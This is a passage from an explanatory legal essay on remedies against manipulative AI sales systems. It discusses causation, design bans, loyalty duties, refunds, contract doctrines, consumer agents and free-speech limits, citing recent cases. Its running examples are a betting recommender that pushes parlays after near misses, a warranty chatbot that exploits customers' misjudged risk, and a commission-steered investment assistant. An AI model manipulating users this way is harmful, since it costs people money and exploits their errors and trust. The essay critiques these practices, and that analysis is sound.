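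An experiment on a group may still not prove an individual's case, because civil courts usually require a claimant to show that the tactic more likely than not caused their decision. If 12% of customers accept a parlay offer after a near miss and 9% would accept the same offer at another time, the timing explains only a quarter of the acceptances. Any one bettor who accepted would probably have done so anyway, although a regulator could still show harm to the group. The tactic has to more than double the acceptance rate before it probably caused a typical customer's acceptance. In the book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, the persuading chatbot had an effect that large, with 61% of its users choosing a sponsored book, compared with 27% of those who used the neutral chatbot.

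Intent becomes easier to prove once an operator's analyst reports that parlay revenue peaks after near misses. If the operator then tests a version without the pattern, sees revenue fall and restores the original, a court could fairly conclude that it chose the tactic. The FTC alleged that Amazon did something similar with a clearer Prime page. Outsiders often learn of such decisions only through leaks. According to EPIC (2026), California passed its law on addictive social media feeds after leaks and whistleblower reports showed that companies knew the feeds were profitable but harmful.

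The operator could also argue that it did not foresee the harm. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI makes a similar argument in a Florida suit over a mass shooting, saying it could not have known what the attacker planned. This defence is much weaker for a sportsbook, because its recommender estimates the revenue from every offer before making it, and the operator's revenue from a bet is the customer's loss.

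### Banning designs and removing conflicts

Proof of this kind is expensive, and some remedies need less of it than others.

| Remedy | What it fixes | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on a design | A known tactic, without proof of intent or loss | Useful personalisation disappears, and systems find substitutes |
| Separating advice from paid promotion | An adviser's financial reason to steer | Someone else has to pay for the advice |
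| Duty of loyalty or suitability | Conflicts of interest, including learned ones | Hard to enforce, and a poor fit for open sellers |
| Liability for losses | The profit from exploiting an error | Causation is hard to prove |
| Undoing the contract | Large, one-sided transactions | Courts decide one dispute at a time |
| Independent consumer agents | Errors that the seller did not create | Agents can have conflicts of their own |

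**Design bans.** In November 2026, New York City banned companies from using personal data to tailor prices (Retail Dive, *The Weekly Closeout*, 2026). Such a ban would stop the warranty shop from quoting $19.50 to one customer and $11.50 to another based on how badly each misjudges the risk. The regulator would need to show only that the shop used personal data to set the price.

The same practice can also help people. A customer who really values the cover at $12 would lose the $11.50 offer and find $18 too expensive. A ban on all personalised betting offers would likewise stop an app from putting a customer's own team at the top of the screen. A narrower rule could let the recommender use a customer's favourite teams but not their recent losses. That would preserve most of the convenience and be harder to evade than a ban on parlay offers for an hour after a near miss, though other data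 might still reveal a loss.

American law already separates advice from promotion in some markets. *Consumer Agents* (Van Loo, 2026) describes state limits on gifts from drug companies to doctors and a 1974 federal law that banned unearned kickbacks in home sales. An equivalent rule for the investment assistant would make the firm take the same payment whichever fund the saver chose, removing the reason to steer that a label would leave in place.

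However, commissions fund advice that many people would not buy. Britain banned them for most new retail investment advice at the end of 2012, and an official review in 2016 found that professional advice was often not cost-effective for people with small sums. This objection to a ban is weaker for an AI assistant, which costs far less per conversation than a human adviser. But a ban would not affect the shop's chatbot if the shop sells its own cover, because no outside payment is involved.

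**Loyalty and suitability.** A duty of loyalty requires an adviser to put the customer's interests first, while a duty of suitability requires only that a recommendation fit the customer's circumstances. If two funds are both suitable for a saver, only the duty of loyalty prevents the adviser from recommending one because it earns the adviser more.

Courts have extended such duties before. Van Loo reports that they came to hold insurance brokers to a standard of reasonable care and, after the mortgage crisis that began in 2007, increasingly treated mortgage brokers as owing borrowers a duty of loyalty. They did so because people expect a car dealer to charge as much as possible but trust a broker who seems to be on their side. In a survey from around 1980, 72% of home buyers wrongly thought that a broker working for the seller represented them. A friendly AI assistant could easily create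 the same impression. Zac and Gal think that proposals for similar duties on AI intermediaries deserve serious consideration.

Duties of loyalty make little sense for a company that openly sells its own product. A betting app that had to put its customers' interests first would have to advise most of them to stop betting. If the duty covered every shop assistant, cautious retailers might stop giving useful advice, such as which washing machine to avoid. Van Loo also accepts that loyalty laws exist only in certain markets and states and are hard to enforce.

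### Paying for losses and undoing contracts

Making a company pay for the losses it causes removes its reason to cause them and leaves it free to personalise in harmless ways. This remedy differs from Hanson and Kysar's enterprise liability because it covers overpayments rather than injuries, and only overpayments that the seller's tactic caused.

To deter a tactic, the payment multiplied by the chance of having to make it must exceed the profit. In the earlier example, the warranty chatbot caused 60,000 overpayments worth $780,000. If the shop expects to lose in court one time in four and then only to refund customers, the expected cost is $195,000 and the tactic is still profitable. Someone also has to bring the small claims. New York City's proposed Power Act would let individuals sue over unfair, deceptive or abusive practices, but Law360's *NYC Power Act May Spur Algorithmic Pricing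 And Other Suits* describes its enactment as uncertain.

A badly designed refund could encourage the risk-taking it is meant to discourage. If bettors could reclaim every losing stake on a parlay offered after a near miss, they would keep their winnings and risk nothing. Paying them 16 cents for each dollar moved from single bets to parlays avoids this problem, because the amount is the same whether the bet wins or loses. The saver's equivalent is a refund of the extra fees rather than of any fall in the fund's value, since the fund might have risen.

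Contract law can also undo the bargain through *undue influence*, an old doctrine separate from the EU rule of the same name. In England, a claimant can either prove improper pressure directly or show a relationship of trust and a transaction that calls for an explanation. In the second situation, the other side has to show that the claimant agreed freely. A saver who moved $50,000 on the advice of a trusted assistant might succeed this way, although a court would have to decide whether a customer's trust in software counts as trust in the firm. The buyer of an $18 warranty would probably have to prove pressure directly, because such a small purchase hardly calls for an explanation.

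American courts can refuse to enforce an unconscionable contract, usually one that was unfairly bargained and heavily favours one side. In *Jones v. Star Credit Corp.* (1969), a New York court applied this doctrine to the $900 sale of a freezer worth about $300. Warranty cover that costs $18 and pays out $5 has an even worse ratio of price to value. But the price also has to pay for the insurer's running costs, and a court would probably compare it with the prices of rival warranties, which may be just as overpriced.

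The betting app would probably survive such a challenge in Australia. In *Kakavas v Crown Melbourne* (2013), a gambler who had lost $20.5 million argued that a casino had exploited his gambling problem. The High Court of Australia rejected the claim, holding that he had to prove a predatory state of mind and that indifference to his interests was not enough. A company that never looks at what its recommender has learned would not meet that test, because it is only indifferent.

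English misrepresentation law would not help either, because it requires a false statement that induces the contract (Young, 2026, *When chatbots mislead*). *AI-Enabled Manipulative Techniques* (2026) points out that the EU's ban on AI manipulation will not apply in the UK and asks whether contracts people sign under such manipulation are valid. Letting customers out of contracts too easily would be unfair to honest sellers. For example, a warranty buyer could get a year's protection for free by asking for the $18 back at the end if nothing had broken.

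### Agents that act for the consumer

Regulators could ban any one manipulative practice, but there are too many to ban them all without treating much of the economy like a utility. Van Loo therefore prefers that the law rely less on policing each sale and support consumer agents, which are third parties that help customers deal with sellers. An AI shopping agent, for example, could visit every retailer, add up the final prices and make the purchase.

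An agent that compares the price of the cover with its average payout would decline it at $18, no matter how the chatbot described a flood. It could do so even if the customer had misjudged the breakdown rate without being misled by the shop, an error that deception law mostly does not address. The evidence that comparison tools lower prices is limited but encouraging. Van Loo cites a study of an Israeli law that made retailers publish prices in machine-readable form. Grocery prices fell by 4% to 5% within two years, though groceries are easier to compare than warranties.

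Sellers have good reason to keep these agents out. Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI company whose agent shops on Amazon for its users. Perplexity called the suit an attempt to suppress a product that undermines Amazon's advertising and upselling, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). In March 2026 a federal judge ordered Perplexity to stop, finding strong evidence that it had broken anti-hacking laws. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed that decision on August 4. It held that the user, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon's computers, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). The Fashion Law's *Can Companies Use Anti-Hacking Laws to Stop AI Shopping Agents?* (2026) suggests that platforms may now try to block agents through their terms of service instead.

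A bigger worry is that the agent may exploit the customer too. Most digital shopping agents earn commissions or advertising revenue from sellers, and customers who use them because they can't easily do the comparison themselves would struggle to notice poor work. Van Loo describes a lawsuit alleging that the shopping app Honey promised to look for coupons but applied worse coupons that earned it a kickback. Van Loo therefore proposes that some agents owe their users a duty of loyalty. Customers could also pay the agent directly, but a fee of $5 a month comes to $60 a year, which is a lot to spend on avoiding one $13 overpayment. The fee would be worthwhile for the bettor who loses an extra $167 a year, if the betting app allowed the agent to filter its screen.

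### Commercial speech and compelled disclosure

In the United States, a company can challenge many of these remedies under the First Amendment. Speech that mainly proposes a sale receives less protection than political speech, but it still receives some. The Supreme Court set the test in *Central Hudson* (1980), when it struck down New York's ban on promotional advertising by electric utilities. Courts ask four questions:

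- Does the speech concern a lawful activity, and is it free of misleading content? If not, the government may ban it.
- Is the government's interest substantial?
- Does the restriction directly advance that interest?
- Is the restriction no more extensive than necessary? Later cases require a reasonable fit rather than the mildest possible rule.

A ban on true but frightening stories in warranty sales would probably fail. Selling warranties is lawful, and the stories aren't misleading if the chatbot states the odds clearly. Preventing overpayment may be a substantial interest, but the state would need evidence that the stories cause people to overpay. It would also have to explain why it didn't just require the shop to show the $5 average payout. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that restricted the use of doctors' prescribing records in drug marketing.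 The Court said that the fear that people will make bad decisions with truthful information cannot justify such a burden on speech. That reasoning is a serious obstacle to any law against using true statements to exploit biases.

Courts apply a more lenient test to compelled disclosure. In *Zauderer* (1985), a lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might owe litigation costs. The Supreme Court held that a state may require factual, uncontroversial information in advertising if the rule is reasonably related to preventing deception and is not unduly burdensome.

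New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act tests how far that principle extends. Companies that use a customer's personal data to set a price must state: "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA." The National Retail Federation sued, and Judge Jed Rakoff dismissed its challenge in October 2025. The Volokh Conspiracy's *N.Y. Federal Court Upholds "Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act"* (2025) quotes his holding that the notice is necessarily accurate, because the duty applies only when an algorithm has used personal data. The retailers argued that the notice makes algorithms sound dangerous, but Rakoff called their predictions about consumers' reactions speculative. Retailers also remain free to tell customers that personalised pricing is a good thing. The Act exempts companies regulated under state insurance law, so some warranty sellers would not have to show the notice.

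The retailers have appealed, and the case appears to be still pending in early December 2026. The Washington Legal Foundation compares the notice to a cigarette warning in *WLF Asks Second Circuit to Strike Down Algorithm-Phobic New York Disclaimer Law* (2026). New York's attorney general replies that the notice helps people find out whether they are paying more than others, according to MediaPost's *New York AG Urges Court To Uphold Algorithmic Pricing Law*. The comparison has some merit, since the notice may alarm customers without telling them whether their price is high or low. A statement of average payout would be easier to defend because it is just as factual and more useful.

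Laws that restrict algorithmic pricing are more vulnerable. On September 29, 2026, Judge Valerie Caproni temporarily blocked part of a New York law that stopped landlords from setting rents on the recommendation of certain software. Devlin reports that Caproni treated the software's recommendations as commercial speech and called the decision a "close call" (*A Recent SDNY Decision Sets Up a First Amendment Test*, 2026). New York asked for reconsideration, and RealPage, the software company, has opposed the request (Law360, *RealPage Says NY Can't Get Redo For Blocked Software Law*). Devlin expects the reasoning to threaten laws against personalised pricing. New York City could answer that its ban regulates the price a company charges rather than speech about that price.

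### Whether AI output is speech

All of this assumes that a chatbot's output counts as speech. The best-known case on that question is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son died by suicide, alleging that the company's chatbot had contributed to his death. She argued that output is speech only if it reflects a human intention to express something, and cited an earlier ruling about a talking cat named Blackie (National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case*). In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway wrote that she was "not prepared" to treat the output as speech at that stage. She also found that users have a right to receive the output and that the company could assert that right for them (Value the Markets' *In lawsuit over teen's death, judge rejects arguments*).

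The question never reached an appeals court in that case because the parties settled in January 2026 (Duffy, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*), and the judge dismissed the suit (Mealey's, *Family Settles AI Chatbot Negligence Suit Against Character Technologies*, 2026). The free-speech group FIRE criticises Conway's analysis as cursory (*Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.*). According to AEI's *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues*, full free-speech protection would probably defeat most injury claims against chatbot companies. The parties to the Florida shooting suit are now contesting the same defence (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

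ICLE makes a strong case that the First Amendment protects AI output. AI companies choose training material and set policies for outputs, much as search engines decide what to rank, and several courts have protected search results. ICLE also argues that an unfairness claim over inaccurate answers would treat speech itself as the injury, so a deception claim is safer for the FTC. The argument is less convincing for a sales chatbot. The warranty customer's injury is a $13 overpayment, and a sales pitch is commercial speech whether a person or a program delivers it. Still, an unfairness claim against a truthful pitch has to pass the *Central Hudson* test, which a deception claim does not face.

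The betting recommender has a weaker claim to protection than either. On August 6, 2026, a federal court largely rejected free-speech arguments by Google, Meta and TikTok against California's law on addictive feeds for minors. EPIC, which filed a brief supporting the law, reports that the court saw nothing expressive in showing users whatever keeps them on a service. It called such a feed "merely a mirror" of users' perceived interests. A recommender that ranks bets by expected revenue fits that description well. The betting company says that no employee chose to pursue people after a near miss, which helps it deny intent but makes it harder to claim that the timing expresses anything. The court's view is in some tension with the rent-software ruling, and appeals courts may have to reconcile the two.

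| Remedy | Likely treatment | Exposure to a free-speech challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Liability for misleading sales | Misleading commercial speech has no protection | Lowest |
| Undoing a contract for undue influence or unconscionability | General contract law, not aimed at speech | Low |
| Statement of odds or costs | *Zauderer* | Low |
| Ban on commissions, or a duty of loyalty for advisers | Mostly regulates payments and professional conduct | Low, but higher for general-purpose chatbots |
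| Ban on timing offers by recent losses | None if the ranking is not expressive, otherwise *Central Hudson* | Uncertain |
| Ban on personalised prices | Disputed | Moderate to high |
| Liability for truthful persuasion | *Central Hudson* or stricter | High |
| Ban on true but vivid sales talk | *Central Hudson* or stricter | Highest |

Consumer agents raise few free-speech problems, but laws that force sellers to share data with them may. On August 5, 2026, an appeals court struck down a New York City law that required food delivery apps to give customers' details to restaurants. The court said the city could have asked customers to opt in, according to Reuters' *NYC law on sharing food delivery apps’ data unconstitutional* (2026). A law that required a sportsbook to send a bettor's records to an agent at the bettor's request would be easier to defend.
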